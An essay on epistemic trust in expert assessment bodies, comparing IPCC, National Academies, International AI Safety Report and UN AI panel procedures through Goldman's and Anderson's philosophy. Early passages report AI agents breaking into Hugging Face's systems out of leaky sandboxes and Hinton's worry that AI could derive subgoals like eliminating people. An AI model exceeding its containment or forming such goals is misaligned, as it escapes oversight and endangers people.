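# Scientific assessment bodies and public trust: the IPCC, the national academies and the International AI Safety Report

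## What problem are assessment bodies meant to solve for laypeople?

An assessment body is a group of experts with a mandate to review existing research on a question and report jointly on what it shows. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for the world's governments. National academies do similar work for their own countries, and since 2023 governments have started two assessments of artificial intelligence (AI): the International AI Safety Report and a scientific panel at the United Nations. These groups run few experiments of their own. Their members argue about the published research and write down what they can agree on.

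Governments request most scientific assessments, but the assessments also matter to laypeople. A layperson (philosophers often write "novice") is someone who lacks the training to judge the evidence on a particular question, so a biologist can be an expert on proteins and a layperson about inflation. Almost nobody can check a scientific claim directly, so people rely on what philosophers call testimony, a statement offered for others to believe because the speaker says it. This works fairly well while the experts agree. When they contradict each other, laypeople have to pick one or give up, without being able to read the evidence that would settle the question.

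The dispute over catastrophic risk from AI is a very clear example of this problem. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind current AI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) that Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone did not seem to him an outlandish estimate, though nobody really knows how to make one. His worry does not depend on a malicious user. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Hinton thinks a system pursuing a goal may derive subgoals of its own, and that these could include getting rid of people.

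LeCun disagrees. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He and Hinton both point to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an interview that Phoenix covered a month later in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton took the break-in as science fiction come true. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did what their makers had asked, and that the "sandboxes" meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed.

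A reader who has never trained a neural network cannot settle this disagreement. Bengio, the third prizewinner, sides with Hinton, as the CBS News headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) shows. That makes it two against one, but it is not obvious how much weight a reader should give that majority.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gave this predicament its standard form in *Experts*, calling it the novice/2-expert problem. Two people who claim expertise contradict each other, and the novice either has no opinions in their field or does not trust those opinions enough to use them as a check. Scientists judging a colleague are better off because they can compare the colleague's views with their own. Some philosophers hold that anyone's plain assertion gives a hearer some reason to believe it, but that principle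 doesn't help the novice, because it supports both speakers equally and they cannot both be right. John Hardwig had concluded that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman asked whether it must be. He did not require the novice to accept one expert's view outright, only to find good grounds for giving it more credence than the other's.

He listed five places where a novice might look for such grounds: the rivals' arguments, agreement by other experts, third-party appraisals of the rivals, evidence of the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records.

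Laypeople cannot easily judge between experts by their arguments, because much of any expert's argument consists of what Goldman called esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot check. A novice is no better placed to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. Goldman suggested an indirect method. If one speaker answers every point and the other keeps failing to, a listener may infer that the first knows more, without following the substance. He called this dialectical superiority and warned that it must be used with care, since a practised debater or a well-coached witness can fake the signs. A layperson may also be unable to tell whether a reply answers the point. LeCun's remark about leaky sandboxes has the form of an answer to Hinton, but whether it answers him depends on why the agents behaved as they did once they were out, which a layperson cannot judge without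 understanding the science.

A layperson could count how many experts take each side. Goldman accepted that the count is useful evidence when nearly all the experts agree, provided they did not simply copy one another. He thought fairly even splits were far more common, and in those the smaller group may be the more reliable one. Hinton and Bengio have spent decades in the same field, and an outsider has no good way to tell how much Bengio's agreement with Hinton adds to the evidence.

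Third-party appraisal includes degrees, prizes and professional posts. Goldman treated these as indirect agreement by other experts, because whoever awards a credential vouches that the holder has mastered the methods and facts the field considers basic. Here the credentials nearly cancel out. Hinton also has a Nobel Prize, but few people would want to decide the question of human extinction on that basis. These men received the Turing Award for making neural networks work, which is a different skill from forecasting what such networks will do to the world.

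Experts' interests are easier for an outsider to look up. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap does not prove that anyone bent a result, since companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well, but it is still a reason for caution. LeCun, who runs a new AI company, AMI Labs, says the other side has interests too. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with the dangers of AI. Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to talk freely about the risks. On money alone, the comparison probably favours Hinton.

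Goldman worried more, though, about a bias that runs through a whole discipline, because then the corroborating experts share it and the novice has no unbiased view to compare with theirs. AI is badly exposed to this kind of bias. A late 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, reports that 42% of people with new AI doctorates stayed in universities in 2011. By 2022 fewer than 20% did, while over 70% went into industry. A layperson who ruled out every expert with a stake in the technology would have few left to consult.

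That leaves track records, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best evidence. Some claims that only experts can assess now can be checked by anyone later. Only an astronomer can predict a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special knowledge, and a novice can recognize this without having that knowledge. A novice can likewise recognize a mechanic's expertise when the repairs keep working.

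Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, has applied this test to Hinton and said his predictions have all been wrong. Hinton replied, in the October interview, that he was not predicting anything. By then he was putting the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and he compared it to the odds that a car will overturn. Nobody would get into such a car, and the number is meant to convey that the danger is serious. That may be a sensible way to talk about danger, but it leaves very little to check, because nobody would be left to confirm a forecast of extinction if it came true. Someone could check and tally both men's shorter-range claims, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year, but a newspaper reader is unlikely to do it.

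Goldman called his conclusion "decidedly mixed". Novices can sometimes verify a few experts by their results and then rely on people those experts train or recommend, but often they can't. He ends by asking what sorts of "communicational intermediaries" might bring the relationship between novices and experts closer to justified belief than to blind trust. He names none, but assessment bodies are an obvious candidate.

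### Anderson's criteria and the climate test

Ten years later another philosopher, Elizabeth Anderson, took a more hopeful view. Modern laws depend on science that most voters cannot follow, which seems to leave citizens of a democracy either ruling in ignorance or handing the decision to experts. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, replied that citizens need to judge the scientists rather than the science, and argued that a person with a high-school education and a web browser can do that.

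The judgment has three parts. The first is expertise, meaning whether the speaker has access to the evidence and the skill to weigh it. Anderson ranks expertise on eight levels, from laypeople through scientists in other fields and active researchers to the field's leaders, with trust rising steeply over the top three. The second is honesty. Conflicts of interest, past fraud, cherry-picked data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents all count against a speaker. The third is what Anderson calls epistemic responsibility, a willingness to answer to other researchers. People fail it when they avoid peer review, go to the press before going to experts, associate with cranks, or repeat a claim after someone has refuted it. Listeners who know no biology can notice this last failure in her example, where a critic of evolution says there are no transitional fossils, hears a palaeontologist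 list a series of them leading to modern whales, and then repeats the claim without responding to the list.

These tests are good at excluding unqualified people, but they are much less useful for deciding between Hinton and LeCun, who both rank at the top.

Anderson argues that once laypeople know which experts to trust, they should ask whether those experts agree. Consensus is general agreement among the relevant experts, and she gives it most weight when researchers with different backgrounds and methods have reached the same conclusion. She thinks laypeople should accept a consensus even if a handful of scientists dissent. "Before a consensus," she writes, "the best course for laypersons is to suspend judgment." She names three kinds of evidence that a consensus exists: surveys of the published literature, polls of the experts, and "consensus statements and reports of leaders in the field",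 such as the reports of the US National Academy of Sciences.

She then tried the method on climate change, using only the first few results of a simple Google search and prominent links from them. In April 2010 a search for "global warming" led to Wikipedia, and from there to the IPCC's 2007 report, which put the chance that human activity had caused most of the recent warming at 90% or more. Wikipedia also led to a review of the scientific literature in which 75% of papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it, and to a survey in which 97% of actively publishing climatologists called human activity a significant cause. Thirty-two national academies had endorsed the theory of human-caused warming.

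The other side's strongest evidence was a petition with 31,072 signatures. Only about 1,400 of the signers claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* took a random sample of 30 from that group and found one active researcher.

This is a strong result for climate, and it draws on assessment bodies at several points. Anderson counts the IPCC report as a literature survey and the academies' statements as consensus statements, so these bodies supply evidence of two of her three kinds. She also treats election to the National Academy as one mark of a leading scientist. When critics attacked the "hockey stick" graph, a well-known reconstruction of past temperatures, the Academy investigated, found errors, and confirmed the substance. Her verdict on climate would hold without the assessment bodies, since the literature review and the poll support it independently. On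 a question that nobody has surveyed so thoroughly, a layperson following Anderson's advice would have to rely mostly on the bodies' reports, and so would be trusting a committee to identify which scientists to trust.

Anderson acknowledges one limit of her method, among others: people who could apply her criteria often do not. She describes an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people the photographs and strong credentials of supposed climate authors. When the author called global warming a high risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted them as a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the author called the risk low, acceptance fell to 51% in the first group and rose to 86% in the second.

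Michael Fuerstein raised a different objection, pointing out that few questions are as clear-cut as global warming. Someone who looks up supply-side economics in the same way finds confusing terminology and no plain report of what economists think. Anderson answered that economists do have a consensus here (at current American tax rates, tax cuts do not pay for themselves) and that knowledgeable people have failed to make it easy to find. This is a fair answer about tax cuts, but it assumes that a consensus already exists and only needs to be publicized. Experts have no such consensus about AI extinction risk.

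### Four bodies

The IPCC grew out of scientific meetings in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985, where researchers discussed evidence that the climate was warming and that people were partly responsible. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988 to give governments a shared account of the science. Its 1995 report concluded that the balance of evidence pointed to "a discernible human influence on global climate", which was a major finding at the time.

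The US National Academy of Sciences is much older, created by an act that Abraham Lincoln signed in 1863. The act requires it to report on any scientific question when a government department asks. It now works with academies of engineering and medicine, and the three, usually called the National Academies, appoint committees of experts to write reports on request.

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments backed a joint review of what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Bengio chairs it. An interim version, published in May 2024, described scientific understanding of such systems as "very limited". The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

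The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the youngest of the four. According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the General Assembly established it by a resolution of 26 August 2025, and it has 40 members from all regions. It first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel aims to give a common evidence base to governments that must decide under great uncertainty, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments want assessments attuned to political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible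 ones.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Readers who turn to the AI reports to avoid choosing between Hinton and LeCun will therefore find someone who has publicly sided with Hinton at the head of both. This need not discredit either report, since a chair is one voice among many and other experts can overrule him. But it raises the first question about all such bodies, which is whether a joint report replaces the word of individual experts or whether readers still depend on particular people whose names are harder to see.

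The second question is what an assessment body's report is worth to someone who cannot judge the evidence alone when the experts have no consensus to pass on. By 2007 climate scientists largely agreed on the cause of warming, and the IPCC could report that agreement to the public. AI researchers are closer to deep disagreement, a lasting split among qualified experts over which evidence and methods count, as well as over the answer. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks* points out that the field has no widely accepted method of long-range forecasting, and experts' estimates of when AI will reach a given level can differ by decades or even centuries. The same article suggests that a useful consensus could be as simple as agreement on what nobody knows.

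## How do these bodies turn many experts' views into one report?

The answers to both questions depend partly on procedure. Anyone who relies on an assessment body also relies on the people who choose its authors and the people who can change their draft. The four bodies give these powers to very different people.

### The IPCC

The IPCC's members are 195 governments, whose delegates meet as the "Panel" in its name. Volunteer scientists write the reports in three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II covers its effects and how people can adapt to them, and Working Group III covers ways of cutting emissions. Each group produces a long report that opens with a Summary for Policymakers, and a Synthesis Report later combines the three groups' findings.

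Governments control the start of the process. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and government delegates then decide whether to have a report and agree its outline, schedule and budget. Some governments have used this stage to keep out awkward subjects. According to *Governmental approval*, a scholarly account of the governments' role, oil-producing countries have resisted terms such as "fossil fuel" to divert attention from the main causes of warming, though an agreed outline still leaves the authors plenty of freedom.

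Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the final choice is made by each working group's Bureau, the officers whom the governments elect to run the assessment. The Bureau may also add experts who weren't nominated but whose publications it knows. It has to aim for a range of scientific views, a mix of newcomers and veterans, gender balance, and authors from a spread of countries, normally including at least two from developing countries.

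The authors' task is to synthesize existing literature, giving priority to peer-reviewed work. They may also use reports from governments, companies and research institutes if they check the quality themselves. Newspapers and magazines do not generally count as sources of scientific information, and blogs, social media and personal communications never do.

Outside experts review the first draft of an IPCC report, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts both review the second, and each government sends one combined set of comments. Every chapter also has two to four review editors, who write none of it and check that the authors have properly considered each substantive comment. After publication, the IPCC posts the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies on its website. A suspicious reader can therefore look up what a government asked for and how the authors responded, although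 few laypeople will want to.

Governments then review the chapters less closely than the summary. They "accept" the chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced without going through them line by line, and the cover must carry the words "but not approved in detail". They "approve" the Summary for Policymakers, which requires delegates to agree on every line. They "adopt" the longer part of the Synthesis Report, working through it about a page at a time. Approving and adopting the whole Synthesis Report takes a session of five to seven working days.

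Delegates may reword the summary, but it has to remain consistent with the chapters, and they should consult the coordinating lead authors, who run the chapters, to make sure it does. After a working group has accepted the chapters, authors may still change them to match the approved summary, as long as they list the changes in writing. The risk that diplomats could use this step to rewrite the science is probably small, because the summary already had to match the chapters' factual content and anyone can see from the list what changed.

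Omission seems a bigger danger than false claims. A delegate cannot easily insert a claim that the chapters contradict, but a government that holds out long enough may get a well-supported sentence softened or dropped, because delegates are trying to reach consensus. *Politics of approval*, another study, identifies the approval session as where political struggle within the IPCC is easiest to see.

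In its governing principles, the IPCC (2013) tells delegates and working groups to "use all best endeavours to reach consensus". If they can't agree on a matter of procedure, the general regulations of the World Meteorological Organization apply. If they can't agree on a report, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". On paper, one country cannot veto a finding, though it can prolong the discussion.

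IPCC authors must identify disparate views that have significant scientific or technical support, along with the arguments for them. They must also record views that do not fit the consensus "but which are nonetheless scientifically or technically valid". Skea (2025), the IPCC's current chair, quoted both rules in a set of slides about its work. The authors, who may hold the majority view themselves, are the first to decide which minority views are valid. Part of the review editors' job is to make sure that the text covers real controversies.

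Lead authors are responsible for their chapters' content, subject to the governments' acceptance. Anyone who thinks they have found a mistake can report it to the IPCC's secretariat. The IPCC will correct only errors that the authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote, so newer evidence or a difference of opinion is not grounds for a correction. If the authors deny the error, a small group from outside the chapter team examines the claim. If people agree that there is an error but not on how to correct it, the chair can sign a public notice called a "contested erratum".

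### The Seventh Assessment Report

This process is slow, and the IPCC completes a full assessment only every five to seven years. The current one, its seventh, formally began in July 2023. Governments agreed on the outlines of the three working group reports in February 2025, according to the IPCC (2026), and experts could comment on the first draft of Working Group I's report from 10 August to 2 October 2026. The IPCC planned to begin reviews of the other two reports' first drafts from early October.

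As of December 2026, the governments had still not agreed when to publish the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report (AR7). According to the IPCC's *Progress with timeline of AR7* (2026), they let the working groups start recruiting authors in 2025 without an agreed schedule, which they put off to a later meeting.

Governments disagree about whether the reports should be timed for the global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's formal review of the world's progress on climate change, which next concludes in late 2028. Many want all three reports out in time to inform it. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal in wanting to wait until after the stocktake to publish the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, sets out the case for more time. The Bureau selected the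 authors only in August 2025, so the faster schedule would give them less than three years, and its opponents say that fitting the reports to the stocktake politicises the science.

The dispute has spread to other business. When the governments met in March 2026, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported friction even in their discussion of the IPCC's own principles and procedures. At their October meeting in Addis Ababa, they failed to agree on a budget. They also failed, for the sixth meeting in a row, to agree on a timetable for the reports, though they had narrowed seven proposals to four. Under the fastest, all three reports would be published between May and September 2028. Under the slowest, the last would be published in July 2029.

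Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that at a further meeting, held online in early December, governments agreed to fund the work for 2027 after all but deferred the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs Working Group I, told the French newspaper *Le Figaro* that the IPCC's announcement was "optimistic" and even "misleading", since the work would go on under very difficult conditions.

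Skea had warned in April that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the stocktake will go ahead without at least some of the reports. The countries that wanted later publication may get it because governments could not agree on an earlier date. Experts are reviewing the drafts, and the delay comes entirely from the requirement that governments agree, not from any scientific finding.

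### The US National Academies

The US National Academies avoid this problem because no government has to approve their reports, although governments pay for many of them. A study begins with a sponsor, often a federal agency, that wants a question answered. The National Academies (2016) explain that their staff and board members work with the sponsor on the study's length, its cost and a "statement of task", which sets out the specific questions. The executive committee of their governing board must approve all three.

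Sponsors have most of their influence at this point, and it can be considerable. An agency that asks how to run a programme better will not get a report on whether to close it, because reviewers check that the committee has kept to its task. The National Academies also use the statement of task to decide what expertise and perspectives the committee needs, so the statement's wording affects both who is appointed and what they discuss.

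The Academies choose the committee, and the first appointments are provisional. For studies under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the US law on outside advice to the government, the public has 20 days to comment on the names, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*. The Academies then consider whether the members together have the necessary expertise and a balance of views. Under the same law, a person with a conflict of interest may serve only if the conflict is unavoidable and the Academies disclose it.

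The policies in the National Academies' *Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* treat a committee's balance separately from its members' conflicts of interest. This is sensible, because someone with no money at stake can still have firm opinions. A committee on a disputed question may need several such people, provided they don't all have the same opinion.

Committees gather information in open meetings and deliberate in private. Privacy makes it easier for members to change their minds or admit that a colleague's objection is good, but it also prevents readers from seeing how members reached agreement and how much each conceded.

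The draft then goes to outside experts whose identities the committee does not know. Under the National Academies' guidelines, these reviewers consider whether the evidence and arguments are sound and whether the committee has answered its question, "not whether they concur with the findings". This instruction is useful when experts are divided, because a reviewer can still pass a well-argued report after disagreeing with its conclusion, and should reject a careless one even if they agree with it.

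The committee cannot give the report to the sponsor or the public until this review is complete, so an agency that dislikes the conclusions cannot edit a draft and has no right to block publication. Under the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*, the drafts and review documents stay confidential even after the report comes out. Readers therefore have to trust that the reviewers were tough and that the committee listened to them. The IPCC, by contrast, publishes its drafts and comments.

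In return, the institution endorses the report. The standard notice in the National Academies' *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017), for instance, describes such reports as both the committee's consensus and the Academies' position.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments gave the International AI Safety Report its mandate, but they do not approve its text. A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition, with Bengio as chair, two lead writers and three chapter leads (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, front matter). The team had full discretion over the content, and more than 100 experts contributed in all. Most of the writers work at universities, research institutes and think tanks in Europe and North America. None lists a major AI developer as an employer, although most new PhDs in the field go into industry.

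The team also had a good deal of freedom to decide what to cover. After consulting widely, it narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It left out some topics from the first edition, such as bias, privacy and copyright. One aim was to complement the UN panel, which has a wider remit.

The AI report's writers synthesize existing research, as IPCC authors do, but less of it is settled. For evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks, they draw on security analyses by AI companies, which have their own interests in what they publish. The second edition also uses new forecasting research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction methods. The IPCC's rules would probably allow most of these sources, since they permit reports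 from industry and other institutions, but climate authors use such reports to supplement a very large peer-reviewed literature.

Specialists outside the team read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior advisers and to an Expert Advisory Panel, with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It also went to about 30 civil-society organisations and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

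The advisory panel gave only technical feedback. Its members could point out wrong claims or missing studies, but neither they nor the companies could insist on changes. The writers promised to consider the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate". Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report, though according to a disclaimer it does not necessarily represent his own views.

The senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report include both Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist well known for doubting predictions of AI catastrophe. Narayanan's frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor is one of the writers. LeCun, the most famous sceptic, is not among the writers, senior advisers or named reviewers, although his former employer, Meta, reviewed the draft.

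Writers and reviewers are less separate for the International AI Safety Report than at the other bodies. Five of the organisations that reviewed the draft also employ people who wrote it: the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and there were dozens of other reviewers, but colleagues are less demanding critics than anonymous strangers.

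Staff of the British government's AI Security Institute run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report together with staff of Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec. The Crown holds the copyright, and a British minister wrote one of the forewords. But no official from Britain or any other country had to approve the report's text.

### The UN panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI is much closer to Bengio's report than to the IPCC. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for their governments or employers. The Secretary-General proposed them from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them. Once appointed, members have full discretion over what they write.

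The governments wanted different things from the panel. In the debate summarized in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the bloc had consistently given priority to the panel's scientific independence. Iraq, speaking for the developing countries, stressed sovereignty, equity and their full inclusion in decisions about AI. All of them could support the resolution because it set up both the panel, where scientists assess the evidence, and a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy.

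The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a few days after the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report*. Governments therefore had the report during their talks but could not amend it. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI and its economic effects to human rights and child safety. The panel will publish annual reports, with shorter briefs on fast-moving issues in between.

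### What each design gains and gives up

The table sets the four procedures side by side.

| | IPCC | US National Academies | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | Governments agree the outline | Sponsor and Academies agree a statement of task | Governments gave a broad mandate; the team sets the focus | The General Assembly set the remit |
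| Who writes | Volunteers whom the Bureau selects, mostly from nominations | A committee that the Academies appoint after public comment | More than 30 writers under the chair | 40 members, from over 2,600 candidates |
| What evidence counts | Peer-reviewed work first, other reports after checks | Research and other information the committee gathers | Existing research, including company analyses and forecasts | Existing research, with consultations |
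| Who comments and who decides on changes | Experts and governments comment; authors decide on the chapters, governments on the summary | Anonymous experts comment; the committee revises | Nominated experts, companies and civil society comment; the writers decide | The members have full discretion |
| Who must agree | Governments, by consensus if possible | The committee, and then the Academies' review | No government; the chair has the last word | No government |
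| Who answers for it | Lead authors for chapters, governments for the summary | The committee and the Academies | The chair | The panel |
| How long it takes | Five to seven years for a full assessment | As agreed with the sponsor | About a year | About four months for the preliminary report, then yearly |

These bodies differ most in who can delay a report. A few determined governments can delay one at the IPCC, and reviewers can at the Academies, at least until the committee has dealt with their objections. Nobody outside the writing team can stop the International AI Safety Report, and no single government can stop the UN panel from publishing.

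Line-by-line approval delays the IPCC's summaries, but it gives governments a strong sense of ownership. A minister whose own delegates agreed to every line of a summary cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign scientists. Approval also gives laypeople a kind of evidence that a panel of scientists alone could not. Saudi Arabia, which sells oil, and the Pacific island states, which may lose land to the sea, have opposite interests in what a summary says about fossil fuels. If both accept a sentence, a reader has some reason to think that it does not lean far towards either of them. But when a topic is missing, a reader cannot tell from the summary alone whether the science was weak or a government objected.

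A slow process also does less harm in climate science than it would in AI. The basic physics of warming changes little from decade to decade, so a five-year-old IPCC report is still a good guide to it. Even an annual report on AI soon goes out of date. The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report stated that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour. By December, agents were often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a weaker standard than "reliably", but a six-year procedure would still be useless for AI.

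Bengio's team can work quickly because it doesn't need anyone's approval, but this leaves governments free to ignore the report and truthfully say they never agreed to its findings. The countries named as having nominated someone to the advisory panel include China but not the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based. The design also concentrates responsibility in Bengio. His opinions matter more to the report's credibility than the IPCC chair's do to an IPCC report, because governments and hundreds of authors share responsibility for the IPCC's work.

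The Academies fall between the two. They work independently of the sponsor once a study starts, and they can match its length to the urgency of the question. Their weakness is that they belong to one country. Other governments have no part in a report to an American agency and, however good it is, no particular reason to feel bound by it.

The UN panel's members have about as much freedom as Bengio's writers and a better claim to represent the world, because every government had a vote in the body that appointed them. But voting for a panel commits governments to much less than approving its conclusions would, and they can still decline to endorse anything it writes.

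### The 2024 proposals for AI

Researchers anticipated these trade-offs before the UN panel existed. In July 2024, the Carnegie Endowment and a research group at Oxford brought together experts on AI and international relations. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues set out the conclusions in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. They thought AI was harder to assess than climate change because its effects are harder to measure and predict and it is more entangled in rivalry between states. They also thought the British-led report had done a lot in a short time, but that its scope was narrow and its mandate was about to run out. The UN was planning its own process, and several other organisations were considering what they might add.

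They concluded that no single process could do everything. Including more countries makes a report more widely accepted but slower to write. Requiring peer-reviewed research makes it more rigorous but excludes the newest information, which AI companies hold. So they proposed two reports. The UN would run a broad assessment on a cycle of several years, with governments deeply involved, much as in the IPCC. They were wary of leaving the UN process entirely to scientists, since it might then lack the political legitimacy that the UN is best placed to provide. A separate group of independent scientists would report every year, only on the risks of the most advanced systems.

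The scientists' half of this plan exists more or less as described. The International AI Safety Report continued after its first mandate ended, comes out yearly, and has narrowed its scope further. The UN half turned out differently. The panel covers the broad range of topics the plan called for, but it reports annually and its members decide the text themselves, with governments confined to the dialogue afterwards. There are now two scientist-led assessments of AI, and the same person chairs one and co-chairs the other. There is no assessment that governments have to approve.

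It is hard to say whether the UN was wrong not to copy the IPCC. If it had, governments might have spent 2026 arguing over the outline of a first report, and the IPCC's troubles that year are a good reason not to give governments control of the timetable. But approval would have forced the United States and China to say, line by line, which claims about AI they were prepared to accept, and readers can't learn this from either of the existing reports.

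## Does a joint report free the reader from relying on individual experts?

The International AI Safety Report has more than 100 contributors, but that does not give it a hundred times the backing of a claim Hinton or LeCun makes alone. Extra voices count as extra evidence only to the extent that they are independent, and people who write a report together are much less independent than people who have never met. It is also somewhat unclear whose word the reader is taking, because neither AI report's writers promise that they personally agree with everything in it.

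### How much do extra voices add?

Two experts are independent when, given the truth of the matter, one's opinion does not help to predict the other's. Goldman explained why this matters with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who has already heard from the guru learns nothing by asking the followers. Similarly, a rumour does not become more credible when a third and a fourth person repeat it if they all got it from one source.

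Goldman proved the point with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability by comparing how likely new evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose five experts are each right 80% of the time, and a reader initially thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. One of the experts, Ann, endorses it. There is an 80% chance she would do this if the claim were true and a 20% chance if it were false, so her endorsement multiplies the odds by four, from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1. The reader should now be 80% confident.

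If the other four reach the same view independently, each multiplies the odds by four again, which brings them to 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. If they copy Ann, they would have agreed with her whether she was right or wrong, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the reader should still be only 80% confident.

Most real experts fall somewhere in between. Suppose that each of the four has a 50% chance of copying Ann and otherwise thinks the question through alone. Once Ann has endorsed the claim, each of them will agree with her 90% of the time if she is right (50% from copying, plus half of 80%) and 60% of the time if she is wrong (50% plus half of 20%). Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds that she is right by only 1.5. If all four agree, the odds rise to about 20 to 1, or 95%, which is not much better than the 16 to 1 from two fully independent experts.

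Even an expert who follows Ann only 40% of the time adds no evidence if they are just as likely to follow her when she is wrong as when she is right. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A colleague's agreement adds evidence only if it is more likely when Ann is right, and Goldman described two ways this can happen. The colleague might reach the conclusion independently, such as through another experiment. Or they might listen to Ann's reasons, look for objections she had missed, and agree only after finding answers to them.

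In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A copier does seem able to add evidence by choosing well whom to copy. Suppose the reader thinks Ann is equally likely to be an expert who is right 95% of the time or one who is right 65% of the time. Her word alone makes a claim 80% likely. If a colleague who knows her work well, and who repeats only the better sort of expert, repeats the claim, the reader can raise that to 95%, although the colleague has done no research on the question. This probably refines Goldman's principle more than it refutes it, because such a colleague is more likely to agree with Ann when she is right. But it matters for committees, whose members routinely take each other's word. A glaciologist on a climate panel has to trust somebody about clouds,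 and will usually know better than a layperson whom to trust.

Unlike experts consulted separately, the people who write an assessment meet for months and rewrite each other's paragraphs. Their opinions are therefore less likely to be independent, but they have many chances to raise objections and see whether anyone can answer them. Goldman thought that a layperson could reasonably presume some independence among scientists, because scientists are expected to criticise one another. He added that the presumption would fail if scientists arrived at their beliefs entirely by negotiating with each other, as some sociologists seem to hold. He did not accept that view of science, but committees do sometimes settle the wording of a sentence largely by negotiation.

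Experts can also depend on one another without meeting. The philosopher John Pollock suggested that a novice may treat experts as independent until there is some reason not to. Goldman replied that people in one field very often share teachers and influences. Five people who have all read the same flawed study are in much the same position as Ann and her copiers. For a body that reviews existing research, the independence of the studies therefore matters at least as much as the independence of the authors. The evidence for global warming comes from thermometers, satellites, ocean buoys and ice cores, which go wrong for different reasons. If 30 authors all rely on a single dataset, the reader has roughly one dataset's worth of evidence.

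### When the experts were going to agree anyway

A further problem is that these bodies exist to produce agreed texts. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. It is therefore already close to certain that its 40 experts will agree on a text by then, whatever happens in AI in the meantime. In Goldman's terms, they are about as likely to agree if a given claim is false as if it is true, so their agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by roughly one, which leaves those odds almost unchanged.

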